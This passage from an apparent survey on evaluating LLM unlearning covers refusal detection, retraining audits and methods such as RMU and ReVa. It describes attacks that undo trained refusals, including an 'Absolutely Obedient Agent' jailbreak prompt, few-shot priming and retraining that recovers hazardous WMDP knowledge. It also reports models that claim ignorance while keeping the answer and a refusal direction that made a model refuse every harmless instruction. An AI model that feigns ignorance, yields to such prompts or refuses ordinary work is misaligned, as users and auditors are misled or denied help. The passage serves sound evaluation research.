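The accuracy of a refusal rate depends on how the refusals are counted. The simplest method is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 such phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. People found 94 refusals. The list flagged 57 replies, 53 of them correctly, and missed 41 refusals that used less direct language. Counting refusals with the list would give a rate of 28.5% instead of 47%.

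Phrase lists also mistake some answers for refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical reply that opens with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then gives advice. A list written for safety refusals may also miss TOFU's refusal templates, which include "I'm drawing a blank on that one." A developer who trained the model on a known pool of refusals can add those phrases to the list, but the model may refuse with phrases outside the pool.

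Trained classifiers and judging models do better than phrase matching. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of replies, while the classifier WildGuard agreed with them on 96.3%. The judging model in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 replies. It also agreed on the reason for declining in 93.5% of the 77 replies that didn't comply. The reason matters in unlearning because users learn different things from a claim of ignorance than from an open refusal.

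The judge should score leaks separately from refusals, because a reply can contain both. "I can't discuss her mother's lighthouse" refuses the question but reveals the lighthouse, and a refusal count would record it as a success. To detect leaks, Singh and colleagues give a judging model the question, the true answer and the reply, and ask whether the reply is correct. Across 360 queries, the judging model agreed closely with human judgments, while ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed poorly. Replacing ROUGE with the judging model changed the ranking of unlearning methods on the RWKU benchmark.

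### Whether the refusal is honest

A model that says "I don't know" may still be able to answer the question. Gu and colleagues test this with questions about hazardous biology from WMDP. Their first measure is the rejection rate, the share of questions that the model refuses. They detect refusals with a list of phrases, which had 87.6% precision and 90.6% recall measured against GPT-4.1 mini's labels on 4,000 replies. Those labels can be wrong too, and the list includes single words such as "unclear" that could easily appear in a real answer about biology.

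After each refusal, they follow up with "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model has kept its refusal if it says "Yes" or refuses again. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all questions on which the refusal survives both rounds:

$$\text{two-round rejection rate} = \text{rejection rate} \times \text{share of refusals kept}$$

One model that had gone through RMU and then refusal training refused 63.4% of the questions at first, but only 26.2% after the follow-up, in which a user mildly questioned its refusals. The follow-up doesn't ask for the fact again, so a "No" shows that the model is inconsistent but doesn't show that it would reveal anything. A tendency to agree with the user would also raise the score.

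For multiple-choice questions, Gu and colleagues add a fifth option, "I don't know", and record how often the model picks it. They then replace that option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California." A model that picks "I don't know" for its meaning should choose it often and the irrelevant sentence hardly ever.

Before this check, models trained with gradient ascent and related methods seemed very honest. After NPO training, one base model chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of questions, but it chose the irrelevant sentence on 71.1% when that sentence took its place. The model was avoiding options A to D and picking E regardless of its content. Gu and colleagues then moved the extra option to a random position among the five, so that a model ignoring the content of the options would select it 20% of the time.

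| Model, with shuffled positions | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Refusals with answer-preservation loss | 22.4% | 19.6% |

The gradient-ascent models' apparent honesty fell to chance. The refusal-trained model did little better, with a gap of less than three percentage points between the two columns. The original model had the largest gap, at just over six points. Training a model to write "I don't know" evidently didn't teach it to pick those words from a list for their meaning. The first column is therefore uninformative without the second.

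### Tests of the measures themselves

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 measures of forgetting. The researchers trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on TOFU's forget set in various forms, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. A measure's *faithfulness* is the chance that it gives a model trained on the facts a higher knowledge score than a model that wasn't, so random scoring would get 0.5. They also tested *robustness*, which is how well a measure's result holds up when someone compresses the model or briefly retrains it. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two.

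| Measure | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.70 |

*Extraction strength* measures how little of the true answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If it needs the first $k$ of $|a|$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|a|}$$

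*Exact memorisation* gives the model the true answer up to each position and measures how often its top choice for the next token is correct. Both measures give the model part of the answer, so they get past a refusal that depends on the opening. If the refusing model needs only "Ilse" to complete "Varnholt's mother kept a lighthouse", its extraction strength is 5/6, or 0.83. The false-answer model would still end with "bakery" even when given the first five words, so its extraction strength is 0. Exact memorisation would give both models 0.83, because each gets one word of six wrong and the position of that word doesn't affect the score.

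Dorna and colleagues also compared unlearning methods, combining four measures of knowledge with measures of privacy and usefulness. Plain refusal training and DPO with refusals had similar overall scores, 0.15 and 0.14, but very different scores on the forgetting component, 0.08 and 0.56. A higher forgetting score means less remaining knowledge, and the retain model scored 0.31, so plain refusal training had barely made the model forget, while DPO had gone well past the retain model. Dorna and colleagues note that other ways of combining the measures produce very different rankings, so a developer should publish the component scores along with any overall score.

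The measures may rank differently on other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated this kind of test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first overall and ROUGE-L second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful but less robust. The poor reputation of word overlap thus comes partly from TOFU's long, formulaic answers, where a reply can match most of the words without giving the correct fact.

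### A minimum set for each purpose

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that evaluations should account for the task the model will serve. The smallest defensible set of evaluations looks quite different for each of the three purposes of unlearning.

| Purpose | Forgotten content | Replies about it | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
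| Deletion request | Forget quality with the gap $D$, and extraction strength, beside the retain model's | Plausibility, and the gibberish test against the retain model | Model utility, and refusal rate on neighbouring people |
| Preventing disclosure | Share of questions on which any wording draws out the fact, according to a judge that also counts partial leaks | Refusal rate from a detector checked against human labels; for wrong-answer training, the share of false replies | Average accuracy and refusal rate on neighbouring content |
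| Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy, which should be close to chance and not far below it, and judged accuracy in free text | Rejection rate before and after a follow-up; "I don't know" against an irrelevant option, in shuffled positions | General knowledge, and harmless questions in the same field |

When the goal is to prevent disclosure, a single leak is a failure, so Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model gets it wrong under every wording they try. With 15 rewordings, some preceded by unrelated questions and answers, this rule raised measured accuracy on the forget set by as much as 43% compared with asking once. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the same rule for the forget set but averages over wordings for the retain set, because judging retained facts by their worst answer would be too pessimistic.

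The worst-case rule can also make a model appear to know content it doesn't. If a model guesses right 5% of the time and its guesses are independent, 15 attempts will produce at least one correct answer on 54% of questions. A company guarding a secret may have to count those guesses as leaks. For a deletion request, the fair comparison is with a retain model scored by the same rule. Developers who can't build a retain model for the deployed model can't compute forget quality either, and would have to test the method on invented people first.

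## Testing whether the information is still in the model

A model may refuse to give the founding year of the World Health Organization and still hold the year in its weights. Deeb and Roger define removal by what is in the model's weights rather than by its answers. For example, the founding year could be 1948 in one world, as in reality, and 1949 in another that is otherwise identical. In each world, a developer trains a model on text that gives that world's year and then applies the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the year, nobody who inspects the resulting weights can tell which world they come from. The two sets of weights may still differ because training involves chance, but the difference doesn't depend on the year.

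In symbols, let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal means that

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits.

Nobody can train a large model in two worlds. Researchers instead put many questions to one model and count how many right answers they can get out of it. Suppose each question has four equally likely options and a tester with no other source of information finds the right one with frequency $a$. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives the least information, in bits per question, that the model must hold:

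$$I \;\ge\; 2 - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3, \qquad h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

At 25% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, the minimum information is zero bits. At 70% it is 0.64 bits, and at 90% it is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. A high score therefore proves that the information is in the model, but a low score doesn't prove that it is gone, because the tester may have failed to find it. Every test below has this limitation, so a developer who wants to claim that the information has been removed should try several.

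### Asking in a different form

The easiest test is to ask for the same fact in another way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (2025), using the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. When they asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, the model replied that the series has no such character, but when they asked who Albus Dumbledore is, it replied that he is the headmaster of Hogwarts.

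The obvious way to change the test for a model trained to refuse is to replace open questions with multiple-choice ones. Gu and colleagues did this using the biosecurity questions from WMDP and a model trained with IDK+AP, their name for refusal training combined with the answer-preservation loss. The table gives their figures for an 8-billion-parameter model, which the paper calls Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another. The third row is the product of the first two.

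| Measure | Before training | After IDK+AP |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions refused | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Share of those refusals kept after a mild follow-up | 94.1% | 35.5% |
| Open questions refused in both rounds | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 71.1% | 70.7% |

The training made refusals more than twice as common, but the model dropped most of the new refusals when the user asked whether it was sure. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions barely changed. On a second model, Zephyr-7B, the same training produced a higher refusal rate, and accuracy again stayed high. Gu and colleagues call this pattern masked knowledge.

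The refusal rate is low partly because of how the training questions were made. Another language model wrote them from biomedical papers, so the trained model had to extend its refusals to facts it had not been trained to refuse. But a developer who wants to suppress a whole field always depends on that kind of extension. The unchanged accuracy is more serious, because anyone who adds four answer options to a question can get the answer about as often as before.

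### Tests that allow no refusal

Gu and colleagues could measure accuracy on a refusing model because WMDP is a forced-choice test, which takes the most probable letter as the answer and never waits for a reply. Dividing a letter's probability by the total for all four gives the model's relative preference for option $k$:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question begins its reply with "I", on the way to "I don't know", with a probability of 98%. The correct answer, A, has a probability of 1.4%, and B, C and D have 0.2% each. In conversation this model would nearly always refuse, but A has 70% of the total probability of the four letters. If refusal training lowers the probability of all four letters by the same proportion, their shares of that total don't change.

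Reading answer probabilities also distinguishes missing information from a failure to follow instructions. After training with IDK+AP, Zephyr-7B's instruction-following score on a common-sense quiz fell from 99.0% to 26.6%. A test that requires such a model to write a single letter might record many failures unrelated to whether the information is still in the model.

When a fact doesn't come with a list of options, the tester can rank possible answers. The tester supplies an opening, such as "The founding year of the World Health Organization is", and compares the probabilities of several endings, such as the years from 1944 to 1953. Because the tester supplies the opening, the model can't start with a refusal. With ten equally plausible endings, a model without the information should rank the true one first about 10% of the time. If it does so for 60% of a long list of facts, it still contains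 many of them.

The endings need to be equally plausible, or the model may favour the true one for another reason, for example because it is a common word. The tester can check for this by running the same ranking on a model that never saw the facts. For a model trained on wrong answers, the tester should also look at the bottom of the ranking, since the training may have pushed the true answer there.

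### Prompts that undo a refusal

A tester without access to the probabilities can still use prompts to try to stop the model from refusing. Chen and colleagues tested several unlearning methods this way, including refusal training. In one prompt, they told the model to act as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". In another, they gave it a few related questions with their answers before asking the real one. They scored each reply by how much of the true answer's wording it contained.

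| Condition | Famous people (RWKU), Llama 3 8B | Invented authors (TOFU), Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| After refusal training, plain question | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| With the obedient-agent prompt | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| With related questions and answers | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| With the most effective prompt or combination | 0.81 | 0.32 |

For the famous people, a prompt containing no facts restored the score to its original level. The refusals had also been hard to produce. A model trained to refuse questions about only 10 people had shown no forgetting, even on plain questions, and the figures here come from a model trained on 30.

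The refusals about invented authors held up much better, but this result rests on 80 questions and is less secure than the table suggests. When Chen and colleagues sampled 50 varied replies to each plain question and kept the best, the score for the invented authors rose to 0.68, compared with 0.91 before unlearning. Some of these replies may have been lucky guesses, but we can't tell how many without the same figure for a retain model.

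Comparison with a model that never had the facts is even more important for stronger attacks. Some of them adjust the numerical form of the prompt until the model produces a given answer. Ren and colleagues describe evidence that this can make a model produce text it never learned, because the attack supplies the information. An auditor who uses such a method should run it on both models and count only the difference in results.

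### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Prompts can only reach what the model can be persuaded to say. Deeb and Roger go further and retrain the model, on the assumption that someone with access to the weights could do the same. Retraining on the forgotten facts themselves would prove nothing, since it would teach them again. Their audit avoids this by keeping two groups of facts apart:

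1. The developer chooses facts that don't help anyone guess one another. That Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 says nothing about the release of *Pac-Man* in 1980.
2. The developer applies the unlearning method to all of them.
3. The auditor splits the facts at random into a training group $T$ and a test group $V$, and retrains the model on the true answers in $T$.
4. The auditor asks about the facts in $V$.

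The retraining gives the model no information about $V$. If it nevertheless answers those questions correctly, it must have held the answers all along, and the retraining only undid the habit of hiding them. Deeb and Roger report the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on } V \text{ after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy of the original model on } V \text{ after retraining on } T}$$

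They retrain the original model too, because practice with the question format can raise its score.

In the audit, gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU and Random Incorrect Answer all had recovery rates above 88% for facts that the model had learned in its original training. The facts came from dated events of the twentieth century, academic subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. RMU did no better when it was made much stronger. Even when it reduced accuracy to 25% on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

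The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the retrained model scores 57%. A model that had lost all the information would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38%. After correcting for guessing, the retrained model has regained about 80% of what the original knew. Most of the information is therefore still in the model, though slightly less than the 88% rate suggests.

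Deeb and Roger also checked that the audit can find knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to some of them while changing only the second half, so the birthdays must have remained in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays stayed at 82%. After retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays, accuracy on the rest rose to 83%. The check was demanding because the unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays, not birthdays in general.

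### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The result was very different for ordinary unlearning of invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient ascent and Random Incorrect Answer. Since the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is close to chance. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. This suggests that the two methods either removed most of the birthdays or hid them too well for the audit to find. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly shallow changes that later training can easily reverse.

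This matters for TOFU, which also adds its facts by fine-tuning. Making a model forget Ilse Varnholt may be easy, so a method's success there is weak evidence that it would work for a real person whom the model learned about in pretraining. Deeb and Roger therefore advise developers to test on pretrained facts. Ren and colleagues add that models tend to lose recently learned material when they train on anything new, so some of the forgetting on TOFU may have little to do with the unlearning method. A developer could check this by training the fine-tuned model on unrelated text for as many steps as the unlearning took and measuring how much it forgets.

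The contrast between refusals about famous people and refusals about invented authors fits this account, but Chen and colleagues attribute it to the developer training on the facts that the test asks about in TOFU, while having to guess what the model knows in RWKU. Both explanations could be right. The birthday experiment distinguishes them better, because Deeb and Roger's methods had direct access to the facts in every dataset and the difference still appeared.

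That difference may not be reliable, however. Deeb and Roger based it on a single dataset, and retraining did bring the forgotten birthdays back in an earlier version of that dataset, which accidentally contained a few names with more than one birthday. They found the mistake when a reviewer asked about duplicates, and the result reversed once they fixed it.

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The table shows accuracy on the test group.

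| Facts | Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | Random Incorrect Answer | 63.2% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Random Incorrect Answer | 65.6% | 26.2% | 52.2% |
| Invented birthdays | Random Incorrect Answer | 99.3% | 61.7% | 73.8% |
| Invented birthdays | Gradient ascent, no retain loss | 99.3% | 23.5% | 87.2% |

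The first two rows broadly confirm the finding for pretrained facts, although the hazardous knowledge came back less completely than in the original audit. The birthday results conflict with the claim that fine-tuned facts are easy to remove. The third row is weaker evidence of this, because the unlearning was too weak to hide most of the birthdays. In the last row, however, gradient ascent lowered accuracy to the level of guessing, and retraining raised it to 87.2%, far above what a model without the birthdays could reach. Fine-tuned facts can evidently survive unlearning too. Differences in training strength might explain the disagreement, and so might the duplicate names if Guo and colleagues used the earlier dataset. For now, the finding about pretrained facts is much better supported than the claim about fine-tuned ones.

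Neither audit included refusal training, so we have no recovery rate for it. We would be surprised if it did well, because multiple-choice options and a one-paragraph prompt already recover most of the answers without retraining.

### Retraining by accident

A model's owner may also undo the unlearning without meaning to. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had reached 0% accuracy on its forget set. Retraining the model on a tenth of the forgotten examples raised its accuracy on the rest to over 60% in the worst case. Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the forgotten content also restored some of the knowledge for most of the unlearning methods.

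Companies routinely fine-tune models for new tasks, so this second result matters for everyday use as well as for attacks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) proposes the right comparison, which is to give the same harmless training to a model that never saw the facts and check that it still can't state them. A developer who plans to adapt an unlearned model, or to release its weights, should repeat the forgetting tests after ordinary fine-tuning.

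### What the audit can miss

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low recovery rate doesn't guarantee removal. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The audit is also resource-intensive, because the auditor has to try several training settings before concluding that retraining recovers nothing. It requires facts that are independent of one another, which can be hard to find. Deeb and Roger had to cut WMDP from about 3,260 questions to 785 to get such a set. A skill such as programming can't be divided into independent facts, so the audit doesn't apply to it.

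Another approach is to examine the model's internal activations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from the activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. The probes succeeded after every major unlearning method the researchers tried, including on TOFU. Goel and colleagues also split the information into a part that only the original model has, which they count as unlearned, and a part that the original and unlearned models share, which they count as residual. More residual information was associated with greater vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data.

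However, these probes only detect that a question about Varnholt is on the forget list. They don't recover the answer, for example that her mother kept a lighthouse. A model that refuses only certain questions has to distinguish them from the rest somehow, so a probe might find that distinction even if the answers were gone. Being able to detect which questions are on the list is a serious problem for a deletion request, where the list itself may be private, but a lesser one for hazardous knowledge. A failed probe also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models trained with RMU, although jailbreaks still extract the knowledge.

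### What counts as unlearning

If refusal training leaves the answers in the weights, it is fair to ask whether it deserves the name. Yoon, Jun and No argue that it does not, since they require an unlearned model to match a retrained one. One common way to make this standard exact uses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

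and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ the retrained one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at zero, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one than under the other. Refusal training doesn't aim at this, and Yoon, Jun and No class it as alignment, meaning control over how the model behaves.

Their standard also differs from Deeb and Roger's. Suppose a publisher asks a developer to delete one article that gives the year the World Health Organization was founded. A model retrained without the article will still give the year correctly, because thousands of other pages include it.

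| Model | Withholds the year in ordinary use | Has no information about the year | Matches a model retrained without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, but ranks 1948 first | Yes | No | No |
| Retrained without the article | No | No | Yes |
| Has lost the year and guesses | Not reliably | Yes | No |

Each model meets a different standard, or none completely. A publisher with a claim on one article can expect only the second model. That model would be useless to someone trying to stop a dangerous method from spreading, because the method would still be available from the other sources.

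Yoon, Jun and No have another objection to judging success by the answers alone. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Teaching it to refuse the original problems would leave that improvement in place, whereas retraining it without the solutions would remove whatever part of the improvement came from them.

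Others accept suppression as a practical aim. Ren and colleagues say suppression may be enough if the model no longer reproduces the material under expected conditions of use, and that developers can then even prefer it to removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* sets the requirement according to the threat: suppression is adequate against the reproduction of copyrighted text, personal data requires some weakening of the internal representation, and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. None of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. Deeb and Roger also allow that safety may not require removal, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak while keeping the information. They still test for removal because nobody can try every jailbreak, so developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists them.

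The two sides disagree less than their argument over the word "unlearning" suggests. Yoon, Jun and No agree that withholding an answer is valuable, and often sufficient when the aim is only to control what the model says. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term if writers added a qualifier and tied it to a stated guarantee. That seems a reasonable rule for developers. A developer who has only trained a model to refuse can say that it declines to answer these questions, but needs evidence from the tests above to say that the information has been deleted.

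The choice of words matters legally when a person invokes the right to erasure. Goel and colleagues go further than Ren and colleagues and read the GDPR as requiring strong unlearning, which extends to the model's internal representations. These are computer scientists' readings of the law, not decisions by a data-protection authority. A developer who plans to answer an erasure request with refusals alone would need a legal opinion on whether suppressing the output is enough. That opinion should take into account that the data may still be recoverable from the weights.

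## Combining refusal with removal of the information

A model trained only to refuse usually keeps the answer in its weights. Methods that disturb the knowledge itself don't teach the model to refuse questions it can no longer answer. When Gu and colleagues put the biosecurity questions from WMDP to Zephyr-7B in open-ended form, it refused 1.9% of them before RMU and only 1.4% afterward. After RMU, it tended to make up answers instead. Several groups have therefore tried to combine refusal training with removal of the information, so that users get a sensible refusal and anyone who gets past it can recover less of the information.

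### Refusal training after RMU

The simplest combination runs two existing methods one after the other. RMU comes first. For a hazardous passage $x$ with $|x|$ tokens, let $h_t$ be the model's activation at a chosen layer on token $t$. RMU minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_t - c\,u \right\rVert^2\right]$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go.

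The random direction has to stay the same throughout training. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B and measured average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with one fixed direction, but only to 53.1% when they drew a new direction at every step, because successive updates conflicted.

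For refusal training, the second step, Gu and colleagues paired their model-written biology questions with ten stock refusals, such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." Each pass over the data used 4,800 of these pairs and 2,200 ordinary questions.

The resulting model refused 63% of the test questions at first but only 26% in both rounds. Part of this drop may come from a mismatch between the training and the test. In the stock refusals, the model declines to discuss a subject, so it could answer "No" to the follow-up without contradicting itself. Gu and colleagues also report that RMU had already made the model do badly on the multiple-choice questions, so a user who pressed for an answer would probably get a made-up one.

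The second stage lowered the model's instruction-following score from 98.4% after RMU to 86.8%, and the number of questions it answered correctly on a test of world knowledge from 1,597 to 1,512. It did not remove any more of the information, so removal depends entirely on RMU. Deeb and Roger recovered most pretrained facts by retraining after RMU, so the combination is best understood as two layers of suppression.

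### ReVa

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), trains the model to refuse without giving it any written refusals. It keeps the form of the RMU loss but replaces the random direction $u$ with a stored refusal direction $r$:

$$L_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_t - c\,r \right\rVert^2\right]$$

To obtain $r$, they wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. They instructed the RMU-trained model to say when it did not know an answer, recorded its activations at the last position before its reply, and averaged them over the 20 questions. They then trained the model for up to 150 steps, with four passages per step, to move its activations on biology text towards $r$. Layer 18 of the model's 32 layers gave the best results.

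Because $r$ is an average, it contains everything the 20 prompts have in common, including the long instruction to be honest. Subtracting the average for questions the model can answer would isolate the refusal better.

The table shows the results on Zephyr-7B. BLUR is a version of RMU that removes conflicts between the forget and retain updates. The last column comes from a separate common-sense quiz, in which the model had to classify its own answer as reasonable or not.

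| Training | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds | Share of refusals kept | Said "Yes" about its own quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% | 87.9% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% | 89.6% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% | 83.0% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% | 91.0% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% | 89.0% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% | 95.4% |

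The model trained with BLUR and ReVa kept nearly all its refusals, but a general tendency to answer "Yes" could account for some of the improvement. Answering "Yes" to the follow-up question counts as keeping the refusal, and the three combined methods rank in the same order on refusals kept as on answering "Yes" in the quiz.

A longer test avoids this problem by using reworded follow-up questions. Over five rounds, the refusal rate of a ReVa model fell by about a fifth from each round to the next, from 64.0% to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and 25.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that ReVa slows the decline, but they didn't test any other method over five rounds.

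ReVa did little damage to the model's other knowledge. After RMU and ReVa, the model answered 1,592 world-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before any unlearning. Training took 6 minutes on two graphics cards, compared with 211 minutes for IDK+AP, the refusal training with the answer-preservation loss. Much of the difference comes from the amount of data, since ReVa used at most 600 passages while the refusal training went through thousands of examples several times.

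These results show that the model refuses more consistently, but they don't show that the information has been removed. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa without RMU, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed at 64.7% and the model refused only 2.4% of the open questions. Any loss of knowledge therefore comes from RMU, the first stage. They didn't study retraining attacks in depth, so we don't know whether moving the activations towards refusal makes the knowledge harder or easier to recover.

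### Refusals that spread along with the direction

Dang and colleagues found a serious risk in using a refusal direction. Their method moves each activation from its original value by a fixed amount along a chosen direction $v$:

$$h_t \;\rightarrow\; h_t^{\text{original}} + c\,v$$

They found $v$ with a simple classifier that separates the model's activations on harmful instructions from those on harmless ones. Using this direction lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on WMDP from 58.7% to 31.8%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless test instructions from 3.8% to 100%. A random direction raised the refusal rate only to 4.8%. On Zephyr-7B, the refusal direction raised the rate from 8.6% to 37.5%.

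The usual test of general knowledge did not detect the problem. Llama-3-8B's score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, because the test is multiple choice and doesn't record refusals. The retain text also helped little, because it consisted of encyclopedia articles and contained no instructions to follow. ReVa uses the same kind of retain text, and Gu and colleagues report results for it only on Zephyr-7B. A developer who tries ReVa on another model should first check how that model responds to harmless instructions.

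The method can also remove refusals. When Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to cancel the refusal component of its activations on hazardous text, its refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on WMDP also fell, to 38.4%, so a developer who looked only at WMDP could wrongly conclude that the model had become safer. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may mask the knowledge instead of erasing it.

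### Distinguishable Deletion

Another approach makes forgotten content look measurably different inside the model, then uses the difference to trigger a refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, measure it with a quantity from physics called free energy. If $z_v$ is the raw score that the model gives to each possible next token $v$, the energy is

$$E = -T\log\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}$$

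with $T$ set to 1 in their main experiments. The reasoning is that a model with a definite answer gives some tokens very high scores, which makes the energy low, while a model without one gives low scores throughout. With only three tokens, scores of 6, 2 and 1 give an energy of −6.0, and scores of 1, 1 and 1 give −2.1.

However, energy can change while the model's confidence stays the same. Subtracting 5 from the first set of scores gives 1, −3 and −4. The energy rises to −1.0, but the model still gives the first token a probability of 98%, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A rise in energy is evidence of forgetting only if the probabilities have changed too.

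The training sets two boundaries for each token, both taken from the original model. It sorts the original scores and splits the vocabulary into a top half and a bottom half. The energy of the bottom half alone gives $m_u$, which text to be forgotten should rise above. The energy of the top half gives $m_r$, which retained text should stay below. The loss penalises tokens on the wrong side:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\sum_i \max(m_u^i - E_i,\,0)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\sum_j \max(E_j - m_r^j,\,0)^2$$

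An ordinary retain loss runs alongside. Once a token has crossed its boundary, its penalty is zero.

The system decides whether to refuse when someone uses the model, after the model has written a reply. It averages the energy of the reply's five highest-energy tokens. If the average is above a threshold halfway between the typical boundaries, the system replaces the reply with a stock refusal. In one test on TOFU, the threshold was −20.6. Questions about forgotten content averaged −12.1 and none fell below −15.6, while questions about retained content averaged −29.2 and none rose above −23.9. The gap was wide enough that the system caught every forgotten question in the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, even under attack prompts.

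Users of a hosted model can't skip this check, but anyone who runs the weights can. Many of the refusal templates are also unsuitable for deletion requests, because they repeat the user's question and cite copyright or privacy as the reason for not answering.

On TOFU's 10% task with Llama 3.2 3B, Yang and colleagues report a forgetting score of 9.5 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for the next best method and 5.9 for DPO with refusals. The score for retained knowledge was 7.8, almost the same as before unlearning. Translating the questions into French hardly changed the forgetting score. Extraction strength, which measures how easily the model completes the true answer when given part of it, fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This measure depends on the model's predictions rather than the finished reply, so the training evidently changed more than the energy.

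Their measure of language quality is less convincing. The method scored 8.7 and DPO with refusals scored 7.5, but the judging instructions gave the highest relevance marks to refusals that mention the question, which their templates do by quoting it.

Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP fell from 64.6% to 25.7% in biosecurity and from 39.2% to 27.4% in cybersecurity, both close to guessing. These are multiple-choice scores, so refusals don't explain the drop. The model's general knowledge score fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. Yang and colleagues present this as an improvement on RMU, which lowered the score to 49.4% in their runs, but Li and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both found that RMU lowered the same model's score by only about one percentage point. Yang and colleagues probably used poor settings for RMU, and its side effects may well be smaller than those of the new method.

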